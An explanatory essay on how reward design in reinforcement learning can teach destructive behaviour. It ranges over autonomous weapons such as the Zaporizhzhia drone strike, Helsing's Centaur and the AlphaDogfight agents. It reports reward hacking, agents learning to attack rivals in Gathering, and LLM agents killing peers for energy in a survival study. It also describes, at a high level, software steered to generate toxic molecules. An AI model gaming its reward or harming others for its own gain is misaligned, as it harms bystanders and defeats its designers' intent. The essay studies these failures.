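# Reward Design, Destructive Behaviour and Autonomous Weapons

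## The basics of reinforcement learning, reward and autonomous weapons

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that it tends to score higher next time. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play chess and Go, robots that walk, and more recently programs that fly fighter aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once a person switches it on, picks and attacks its target without any further human decision. The two subjects are connected by the question of whether a machine scored on its results in the world will learn to get those results by destroying things.

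Reinforcement learning might lead a machine to behave destructively, because breaking an obstacle is often the quickest way past it and a reward that depends only on the result does not penalise the damage. Weapons complicate the question because their designers want some destruction. For a weapon, what matters is whether training teaches the machine to destroy only what its designer intended.

### Agent, policy, reward and return

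A household robot that clears the table after dinner is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions, and has been trained or instructed to achieve something. It observes plates and glasses through a camera and acts by moving an arm. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. An *episode* is one complete attempt, here from the end of the meal until the table is empty or time runs out. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number for what happens during training. The engineers might choose a very simple one that gives the robot one point at the moment the camera shows a bare tabletop and nothing otherwise.

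The quantity that training pushes upward is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the reward at each step, T for the number of steps, and γ (gamma) for a discount factor between 0 and 1. The return is then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

With γ at 0.9, a point received at step 3 counts for 0.81, and one received at step 20 counts for about 0.14.

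At first the arm moves more or less at random. When an episode happens to end with a higher return than others, the algorithm changes the numbers in the network to make the actions in that episode more likely. Nobody tells the robot how people clear tables. If carrying the dishes to the kitchen takes twenty steps and sweeping them onto the floor takes three, the return from sweeping is about six times as high. The broken plates are a *side effect*, a change the agent makes to the world that doesn't affect its reward.

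The reward function is usually used only during training. Engineers then copy the trained policy into the machine, where it runs without receiving a score. A kitchen robot, for example, follows a rule that earlier scores shaped. Much of the training takes place in a simulator, because a real arm would break many plates while learning. The events that earned the score may therefore have happened only in simulation.

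### What the designer wants, what the reward measures, what the policy pursues

Discussions of such machines often confuse these three. In the dinner-table case, the family wants clean, whole dishes in the kitchen, but the reward function measures how bare the tabletop appears in a camera image. That measurement is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. Nearly every reward in practice is a proxy, since no sensor can measure whether a robot has behaved considerately. When the robot sweeps the plates onto the floor, it scores well on the proxy reward but fails to do what the designer wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

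The policy can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Suppose the engineers fix the score so that it counts only unbroken dishes that reach the kitchen, then train the robot in homes where all the dishes happen to be white. The robot may learn to carry white objects rather than dishes. In a house with blue plates and white napkins, it would leave the plates and take away the napkins. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

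The distinction matters because the two failures need different repairs. A better reward function fixes the sweeping problem but not the napkin problem, which requires more varied training. The distinction also means that nobody can determine a policy's behaviour just by inspecting its reward function, so anyone who wants to know what the robot will do in a new house has to test it.

### Scoring results and scoring actions

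The single point for a bare table is an *outcome reward*, given for a result regardless of the actions that led to it. The engineers could instead reward actions they approve of, with one point for gripping a plate by the rim and another for setting it down beside the sink.

Outcome rewards are attractive because the engineers do not need to know how to do the job themselves. The agent may find a method that nobody would have written down, which is much of the appeal for a task like air combat. But that freedom also allows destructive methods, such as a robot breaking plates as it handles the dishes. Rewarding only approved actions prevents most of these, but it limits the robot to the engineers' own idea of the job and takes a lot of work to specify. It can also reward useless behaviour. A robot that earns a point every time it sets a plate down by the sink can keep earning points by picking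 up the same plate and setting it down again.

Most real systems mix the two. An arm that moves at random may never clear a table, so it would never receive an outcome reward to learn from. Engineers then use *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards so that an agent can learn a task whose real reward is rare. They can also leave the reward unchanged and limit the agent's behaviour. *Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises reward subject to a limit on a separately measured cost, such as no more than one broken plate in a hundred dinners. *Run-time assurance* adds a separate, simpler system after training that overrides the learned policy when the agent nears a forbidden state. For example, a cut-out might stop the arm whenever it moves fast near glass.

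### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. An aircraft with no pilot aboard does not meet this definition if a person chooses its targets.

Drones in Ukraine have varying degrees of autonomy. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a *New York Times* investigation by Kramer (2026), describes older models that a human pilot steers through a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, and others that fly to coordinates entered beforehand. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches the video and chooses what to hit. With an AI-assisted drone, the remote pilot still selects the target, but software then keeps the camera on it and flies the final stretch, which soldiers call the "last mile". In a fully autonomous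 drone, the software also makes the final selection.

These designs differ in how long a person keeps an *operator veto*, the power to stop a particular attack before it happens. The pilot of an ordinary remotely controlled drone keeps the veto nearly until impact. With last-mile guidance, the operator keeps it for as long as the link lasts. If a drone has no link, its operators lose the veto at launch.

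The Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon does not involve learning. A landmine comes close to meeting it with just a pressure plate and a fuse. Conversely, a fighter jet flown by a program trained with reinforcement learning is not an autonomous weapon if the human in the cockpit decides whether to shoot.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. According to drone experts and Ukrainian officers Kramer interviewed, human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. Near the station, it chose its exact target without them, most likely the propane tanks, because it had been trained to recognise and strike such tanks.

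The evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators who took apart the wreckage from this and other attacks on the city. They found no antennas, but they did find Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are made by the American chip company Nvidia and sell for a few hundred dollars. Officials said the computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code showing which kinds of target it could recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the investigation, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article. The reporters photographed modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures what the modules were.

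A missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering by radio, since a munition that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The evidence for self-targeting is the camera, the computer and, above all, the target types in the code, though for the fatal drone outsiders have only the officials' word that the code listed them. The case is still fairly strong. But "guided entirely by AI" suggests more autonomy than the drone had, because a person chose the gas station and the machine chose what to hit there. The drone killed people when it crashed on the way to a different target, so it did not select them.

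These may not have been the first such deaths. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer only that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. A month before the strike, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) had relayed a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer described a battlefield test from two years earlier. The manufacturer said that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that two Russian soldiers died. *Line Crossed?* describes the test as a one-off.

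Nothing published connects the Zaporizhzhia strike with a reward function. Kramer describes image recognition, in which developers can train a system on thousands of pictures until it can recognise a "river" or a "military truck". This is usually *supervised learning*, in which each training example comes with the correct answer and the algorithm reduces the gap between the system's answer and the correct one. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description doesn't settle which method was used, because virtual reality can supply either artificial pictures for an image recogniser or a simulated world in which an agent learns to fly through reward.

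This difference affects what kind of error to expect. A recogniser that mistakes a delivery van for a military truck has made a perceptual error. Its training scored labels, so it learned nothing about how to achieve results. Critics of autonomous weapons have good reason to worry about such errors, especially failures to tell civilians from combatants. Kramer also reports the opposite argument, that a weapon that identifies its target before striking is safer than a shell that hits whatever it lands on. The strike is evidence about autonomy and the loss of the operator veto, but not about how rewards shape behaviour.

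The same is largely true of the war as a whole. Both armies use AI in several drone models, but Meduza reports that machine vision has so far worked at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Fully autonomous targeting is still in trials. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces are testing it too, in Crimea.

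### Where armed forces now train by reward

Supervised learning needs someone who knows the right answer, such as whether a picture shows a propane tank. In an air battle, nobody can write down the correct movement of the controls for every fraction of a second, but everyone can see afterwards who won. Reinforcement learning suits tasks of this kind, so it appears more often in air combat and in research on simulated swarms than in the cheap drones over Ukraine.

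The clearest public example is Centaur, an air combat agent from the German company Helsing. Helsing (2025) announced that Centaur had flown a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, and that it had been trained by self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by fighting versions of itself. The company claims that the agent gains decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. The flights tested combat beyond visual range, where opponents detect each other with sensors and fire missiles from a distance. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the opponent was a crewed Gripen D, and that the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle. In some runs they also cut off the data from command and control to see how the agent performed without it. Centaur flew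 the manoeuvres and then cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. A safety pilot could take back control of the aircraft at any time.

Centaur was not an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross definition, but it is a military policy trained with reward. Helsing's announcement does not describe the reward function, so an outsider cannot tell whether Centaur was rewarded only for shooting down the opponent or also for staying alive and keeping clear of other aircraft.

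In the United States the picture is harder to read. The Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside crewed fighters, and ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the manufacturers Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026. The service wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. Progress this year has been quick:

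- In February the software company Shield AI flew its autonomy program, Hivemind, on Anduril's YFQ-44A for the first time, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026).
- In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders in the air, and the jet's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.
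- In November Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation with tactics for combat beyond visual range, which Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports as a first.

Shield AI's February announcement does not explain how Hivemind learned its behaviour, and Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force gave no details of the software used in the October test. The evidence that Hivemind was trained with reinforcement learning is circumstantial. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which, according to Janes, had applied the method to jet aircraft and built an agent that beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulation. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer at the company describes its work on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew mock dogfights under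 AI control. The agents for that project went through millions of simulated fights a day against a league of increasingly strong opponents. He says the same development methods are shaping the company's other programmes, and that Shield AI uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", as one technique among several. Some of Hivemind's behaviour on the new jets was therefore probably learned from reward, but the company has not said which parts.

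Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) is a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. "Reinforcements" here means extra forces, so the name doesn't show whether the software is trained by reinforcement learning. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the programme aims to develop AI-driven tactics for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, first on F-16s with people aboard and later on an uncrewed combat aircraft. Aerospace America reports that the programme made its first autonomous flight in July 2026, with a test pilot who handed control to the software after take-off and took it back for the landing.

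Helsing has gone further in the same direction, and its training method is public. *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Centaur won several simulated air battles against two experienced pilots at a demonstration for a German minister in September 2026. Helsing produced this result on its own simulator. The company is also building an uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa, which is eleven metres long and weighs four tonnes at take-off. Centaur will carry out its missions, according to *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing* (Taylor, 2026). The jet should first fly in early 2027, and the attack version should enter initial service in 2029, according to *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing* (Taylor, 2026). In the Gripen, the agent passed its firing cue to a pilot who could ignore it. The CA-1 has no cockpit, so the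 decision to fire will be made either by the policy or by somebody on the ground, over a link that an enemy will try to cut.

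## How a reward for an outcome selects the means

Helsing has not published Centaur's reward function. But a reward changes a policy in much the same way whether the policy controls a fighter jet or a warehouse robot, so a small example is enough to show how rewarding an outcome can teach an agent to break things.

### The learning update

The agent chooses each action partly at random, using probabilities from its policy, so it tries different actions in different episodes. As with the table-clearing robot, training then makes the actions in an episode more likely if the return, G, was higher than usual, and less likely if it was lower.

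The algorithms that do this most directly are *policy-gradient* methods. Write θ (theta) for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a when the agent observes s. After each episode the program makes the update

θ ← θ + α (G − b) Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to nudge the network to make the action the agent took at step t more probable. The sum runs over every step of the episode. The baseline b is usually the average return of recent episodes, so G − b is positive after an episode that went better than usual and negative after one that went worse. The small number α keeps any single episode from changing the policy much.

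The reward enters this formula only through G. If the robot smashes a window at step 3 and the episode ends well, the update makes smashing more likely, by the same arithmetic it applies to a left turn. It also reinforces actions that did no good, such as a pointless spin, because it credits everything the robot did in the episode. Over many episodes these accidental effects average out, since pointless spins turn up in bad episodes at least as often as in good ones. The robot is left with a tendency towards actions that, on average, come before a higher return.

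### A crate, a corridor and a glass partition

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for bringing a crate to a dock and nothing for anything else. It can go round by a corridor, which takes 10 steps, or straight through a glass partition, which takes 4. By either route it delivers the crate 90% of the time and drops it the other 10%. The discount factor is 0.95 a step, and the point arrives after the last step, so it shrinks once for every step the robot has taken. The average returns are

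corridor: 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

glass: 0.9 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.73

So training favours the route through the glass. While the robot still takes each route half the time, its average return is about 0.64. A successful trip through the glass returns 0.81, so the update makes such trips more likely. The update makes successful trips down the corridor less likely because they return 0.60, which is below average, even though the robot delivers the crate and breaks nothing.

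Breaking through the glass is the better route only because of the discount. Without discounting, both routes are worth 0.9 and training favours neither. With a discount of 0.99 a step, the gap between them shrinks from 0.19 to 0.05. But most practical rewards include some time pressure, either a discount or a small penalty for every step, because designers want the job done promptly. With the original discount, breaking through remains the better route until its success rate drops below about 66%.

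The engineers could penalise the robot for breaking the glass. If they apply the penalty at the end of the route, whether or not the crate arrives, it is also multiplied by 0.95⁴, and it must exceed (0.733 − 0.539) / 0.815 ≈ 0.24 before the corridor becomes the better choice. If they apply it only to successful deliveries, it must exceed about 0.26, because a robot that breaks the glass and then drops the crate receives no penalty. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the robot's return but does not change its choice of route.

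The 0.24 threshold also applies only to this building. If the corridor took 20 steps, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.50. The threshold depends on the length of the detour, not the price of a new pane, so an engineer who bases the penalty on that price may set it far too low.

### Indifference to damage

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the general problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. They wrote that if the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. They explained that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly assigns no value to the rest, so an agent trained on it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

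A robot that is indifferent to damage can behave differently from one rewarded for causing it. If the engineers move the glass partition off the direct route, the crate robot leaves it alone, because breaking it would take time and earn no reward. A robot given a bonus of more than about 0.10 for breaking glass would go two steps out of its way to smash a pane. In the original building, both robots go through the partition, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them there.

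Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them. Most changes made by a machine that is indifferent to those preferences will therefore make things worse, such as knocking over a vase that someone deliberately put on a table.

They also saw the limits of penalising specific kinds of damage. A designer who foresees that a robot might break the vase can penalise that, but the robot might short out an electrical socket or gouge the wall, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. The repair in the crate example worked because the engineers already knew about the glass. Researchers have proposed penalising changes to the surroundings in general, but then they have to define what counts as a change.

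Banning all damage would be wrong. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a 2021 guide, points out that knocking over a vase is acceptable to save someone's life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. An agent would have to weigh everything around it, including things its reward leaves out, against the importance of its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) adds that an agent cannot avoid some side effects if it is to finish its task, and that side effects range from ones people can largely ignore to safety-critical failures.

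Ordinary algorithms find such shortcuts. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small grid worlds. In one, a movable box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. It can take a shorter path that pushes the box somewhere it cannot be pushed back from, or a longer path that keeps the box recoverable. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter. Both algorithms earned high reward without regard to whether the box could be moved back.

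Leike and colleagues acknowledged that grading an agent by a rule it never saw might seem unfair, but replied that the mismatch was deliberate, because designers of real systems leave things out too. That seems right to me, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither algorithm had any means of taking the box into account, so the result mostly confirms the arithmetic.

### When agents do not learn destructive means

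An agent doesn't learn a destructive shortcut that it never tries. In the simplest version of the crate example, one adjustable number sets the probability p that the robot goes through the glass, and the average push that training gives this number is

p (1 − p) (0.73 − 0.54)

When p is one half, the push is about 0.05. When p is 1%, it is 25 times weaker, and when p is zero, the push is zero, however much better the glass route would be. A simulator in which glass is as solid as brick has the same effect, because the robot can't learn there that real glass breaks, however long it trains. This protection is accidental, and engineers may remove it without noticing if they add more random exploration or make the simulator more realistic.

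Agents also don't keep destructive habits that are slower or riskier than the alternative. In another of the gridworlds, a robot on an island breaks if it enters the water, which ends the episode before it can collect its 50 points. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The reward corrected the behaviour because breaking the robot reduced the agent's own return. Leike and colleagues note that an agent has an incentive to overcome a difficulty that reduces its reward, but no incentive to correct a fault in the reward function.

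Finally, damage may already lower the return, either because the engineers added a penalty, as in the warehouse, or because of the task itself. If an episode lasts a whole shift and broken glass on the floor keeps puncturing the robot's tyres, the robot may learn to use the corridor without any penalty. But the task has this effect only when the damage hinders the robot within the episode. If the glass cuts a night cleaner's hands after the shift has ended, the robot's return doesn't change.

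### Agents that learned to attack each other

The crate robot is only a calculation, but Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained learning agents in a game where the obstacle was another agent. In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. Each player can also fire a beam ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Neither player gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

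Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action. The training program corrects these estimates with the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a on observing s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is what the agent observed next. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. Under this rule, a shot that brings no reward itself can still end up with a high estimated value. Being alone among the apples leads to points, so the estimate for that situation rises, followed by the estimate for the shot that produced it. The agents were sure to try the beam because they began by choosing at random among eight actions, including firing.

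The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after two hits. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and then measured how often the agents fired. The agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals were long, and fired less where apples were plentiful or removals were short. DeepMind (2017), the company where the team worked, described the agents as learning that it may be better to tag the rival and gain time alone with the scarce apples.

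When apples were most plentiful, they grew back faster than one player could collect them, so the agents gained nothing by removing a rival and did not learn to attack.

The crate robot in the warehouse broke the glass because it discounted the future, and a more patient robot would have had less reason to. In Gathering, by contrast, the more patient agents attacked more, probably because attacking takes time now and yields apples later. Whether patience makes an agent gentler therefore depends on whether the destructive option is the quick one or the slow one.

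Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive in Gathering. In Wolfpack, the paper's second game, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, so greater capability does not always lead to more violence. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by difficulty. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while in Wolfpack hunting together is harder than hunting alone, and a larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour. Giving the agents a larger store of past experience reduced aggression in Gathering, because the extra experience helped them learn to dodge the beam more than it helped them learn to aim it.

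The team then matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones and tabulated the returns. Most of the settings that formed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither attacks than if both do. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets to collect apples alone.

I'd treat this as good evidence for the mechanism, because the agents learned to hit each other even though nobody rewarded the hits. I think it is poor evidence about how often the mechanism operates elsewhere. The world is a small grid with two players, an "attack" is a temporary time-out, and the measure of aggression counts all shots, including those that miss.

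### Later experiments with the same kind of game

Whether the aggression also harms the group depends on the game. In Gathering, the apples return on a fixed timer, so removing a rival doesn't make more grow. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes aggression there as wasting time and reducing total welfare. In a related game, Harvest, players who pick too greedily can strip the field. *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which the agents explored at first, then overharvested until everyone's returns collapsed, and eventually learned to use a time-out beam strategically. With fewer players active, the apples regrew and the remaining players could harvest them. The agents made the harvest sustainable by excluding competitors rather than by restraining themselves, and an overseer who checked only whether the field survived would have counted this as a success.

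Other researchers have changed what the agents optimise. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents an aversion to unequal outcomes and found more cooperation in several games of this type. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that combining altruistic and fairness preferences induces cooperation, and contrasts this with standard agents, which update their policies only to maximise their own reward. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) studies programs that play Gathering and a cleaning game. Cooperation there comes from optimising the joint outcome and is not an equilibrium among self-interested players. In all of this work, the researchers had to include the other players' interests in the objective.

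The incentive remains with newer models. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applied Leibo's test for a social dilemma to the language model GPT-6-Luna, which played all five agents, each instructed either to cooperate or to look after itself. In the cleaning game, an agent earned more by exploiting four cooperators than by cooperating with them. It exploited them by eating apples while they cleaned, without attacking anyone. When the other four were selfish, an agent earned more by cleaning than by being selfish too, because apples grow only if someone cleans. A conflict between individual and joint reward therefore needn't produce violence, since the form that selfishness takes depends on what the game rewards.

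Some language models attack under scarcity. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with little energy and no new source of it. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while GPT-4.1 and two Claude models never attacked. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate dropped to 17%. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so the exact rates are imprecise. The models are also now old. More importantly, the agents were not trained by reward inside the simulation. Their behaviour came from earlier training and the wording of the prompt, so it resembles what happened in Gathering but does not confirm the mechanism.

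### When the reward is for harm

A reward can also favour harm directly. The best-known example comes from drug discovery. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug development company, how someone might misuse AI in its field. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company altered a piece of its drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules that the university describes as highly toxic. Filippa Lentzos, a researcher at King's, and her co-authors from the company and elsewhere published the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and called it a wake-up call for their colleagues.

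The exercise is relevant here whatever search method the software used, because any method that climbs a score will follow the sign of its terms. Write the score as

R = (value of the result) − c × (harm)

When c is above zero, harm lowers the score, and the search avoids it if c is large enough. When c is zero, harm has no effect on the score, as with the robot that had no penalty for the glass. When c is below zero, harm raises the score, so the search favours it. The company had built a toxicity predictor to keep toxic compounds out of medicines, and the same predictor served to find them. Any penalty for harm requires a measurement of harm, and anyone who can edit the score can turn that measurement into a target.

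Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only a software prediction, and the exercise did not test whether anyone could manufacture or use them. People also chose the harmful objective deliberately, reversing the penalty to find out what would follow; it did not arise by accident in training. On manufacture, the researchers reply that many companies offer chemical synthesis and that few checks exist to stop them from making new toxic agents, which is a reason for concern.

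Four years later, the official view is similar. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which works to implement the international ban on such weapons, asked a group of 15 experts to assess AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group concludes that people could misuse AI chemistry tools to design or modify toxic chemicals with less expertise and time. It also expects these tools to help the organisation anticipate new threats. Automated laboratories, which might make it quicker to turn a design into a substance, are still most common in advanced research settings, but the group expects them to spread.

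A weapon's designers reward it for destroying the target, as the company rewarded toxicity, and they may leave nearby people and buildings out of the reward, as the warehouse engineers left out the glass. Training then pushes the policy towards destroying the target. Whether it spares everything else depends on whether hitting other things would waste time or ammunition or make it miss the target.

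## Air combat agents and what their reward left out

Both the scoring rule and much of what the trained agents did are public for one weapon-like task, simulated air combat. Between November 2019 and August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights, close-range fights where each aircraft tries to point its gun at the other. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events, and *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account of them. The trials were a precursor to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that later put such agents in a real jet.

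### What the simulator scored

The simulated guns fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose Lockheed Martin team came second, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

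(3000 − d) / 2500

An attacker did 1 unit of damage a second at 500 feet from its target, half a unit at 1,750 feet and none at 3,000 feet. It also did no damage closer than 500 feet. The simulator's reward depended only on the damage an agent dealt. An aircraft lost the fight when its health ran out or when it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, which pilots call the hard deck.

This formula favours an aircraft that keeps flying straight at its opponent. If the aircraft approaches head-on at a steady closing speed and holds the opponent in its cone, the damage it has done by the time the gap is x feet is proportional to (3000 − x)². If it turns away at 800 feet, it gets (2200/2500)², or about 77%, of the reward it would have got from that pass by continuing to 500 feet, and it gets nothing for the extra distance between the two aircraft.

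### Heron's agent

The winner was Falco, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained it over about five weeks on at least 4 billion examples, in fights against a league of 102 agents. These agents differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the plane, so that Falco would learn to beat many styles of opponent.

Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4 in the final. On 20 August 2020 it fought an F-16 instructor pilot with more than 2,000 flying hours, known only by his call sign, Banger, and won 5–0. Falco manoeuvred hard from the start to take gunshots from ahead of its opponent. DARPA's commentators called it "hyperaggressive" and credited it with "superhuman aiming ability". Most of the fights ended around when the two aircraft first passed each other. According to DeMay and colleagues, Banger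 survived those early passes only in the fifth fight.

The simulator helped Falco by giving every agent the exact position, speed and attitude of its opponent, which no real sensor can do. Falco also never had to decide when to fire, because the cone did damage automatically. Banger also had advantages. He sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so he felt none of the physical strain of hard turns, and he could change his tactics between fights while Falco's policy stayed fixed.

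### The separation rule and the altitude limit

In training flights, Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other. They also may not fire their guns from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out nearly head-on shots. The simulator didn't enforce either rule, and breaking them didn't affect the score. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely".

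That includes the aircraft Banger was flying. He said that following the training rules builds habits, so a human may be uncomfortable in a position where he could run into something, and the AI would exploit that.

Sinking below the hard deck, the minimum altitude, lost an agent the fight, but flying through the 500-foot bubble did not. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said that in earlier trials his team's agents had gone below the hard deck almost 50% of the time when they were on the defensive. Heron's goal for the final was zero breaches. In the fifth fight Banger descended to the hard deck, apparently hoping that Falco would fly too low, but Falco stayed above it. Falco had learned to respect the hard deck, but it still flew through the bubble.

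The earlier failures also show that an agent may not learn to follow a rule even when the rule counts in the score. One possible reason is that an aircraft under fire is about to lose anyway, so a risky dive would barely worsen its result. Aviation Week does not report what Heron changed in its training to aim for zero breaches.

### Lockheed Martin's policies

Heron's result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because nobody trained a second Falco with the separation rule in its score. Lockheed Martin's work comes closer to a controlled comparison. Pope and colleagues trained three policies on the same observations but with different shaped rewards, then trained a fourth policy to choose among them ten times a second. They shaped the rewards because an agent flying at random almost never gets its opponent inside a two-degree cone.

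The first policy earned reward for staying behind the opponent and lost some for letting the opponent get behind it. It learned to chase from behind. The other two, which the team called shooters, earned reward for pointing the nose at the opponent, whatever the angle of approach. They learned to attack from every direction, and only they attacked head-on. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the team also started the chasing policy from a wider range of positions.

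The comparison between the two shooters is cleaner, since they had the same kinds of starting position and the same list of reward terms. They differed in how the reward for a shot, and the penalty for being in the opponent's sights, changed with distance. The "aggressive" shooter got more reward for close shots. It went for the shots that did the most damage, even when they left it open to a counter-attack. The "conservative" shooter got the same reward at any range, and tended to hold a firing position even if each shot did little damage. It also evaded harder, because the penalty for being in the opponent's sights was as large at long range as at short range.

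The evidence for these descriptions is fairly thin, because experts, including a former pilot, judged the behaviour by watching a few recorded fights. The shooters do seem to have had different strengths. Against the team's most aggressive combined agents, the conservative shooter won about 28 fights in 100 and the aggressive one 19. Against the most defensive combined agents, each won 22.

In another of the team's trials, leaving a rule out of the reward did not clearly lead the agent to break it more often. The team removed two penalties from the reward of the choosing policy, one for low altitude and one for pointing away from the opponent. This version lost 3 of 300 test fights by going through the hard deck. Of two later versions with both penalties restored, one also lost 3 fights that way and the other lost none. Removing the altitude penalty seems to have had little effect on these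 losses because the policies the agent chose among had already learned to stay high. The agent was worse at winning without the two penalties, though the team had also changed the starting positions by the time it trained the later versions.

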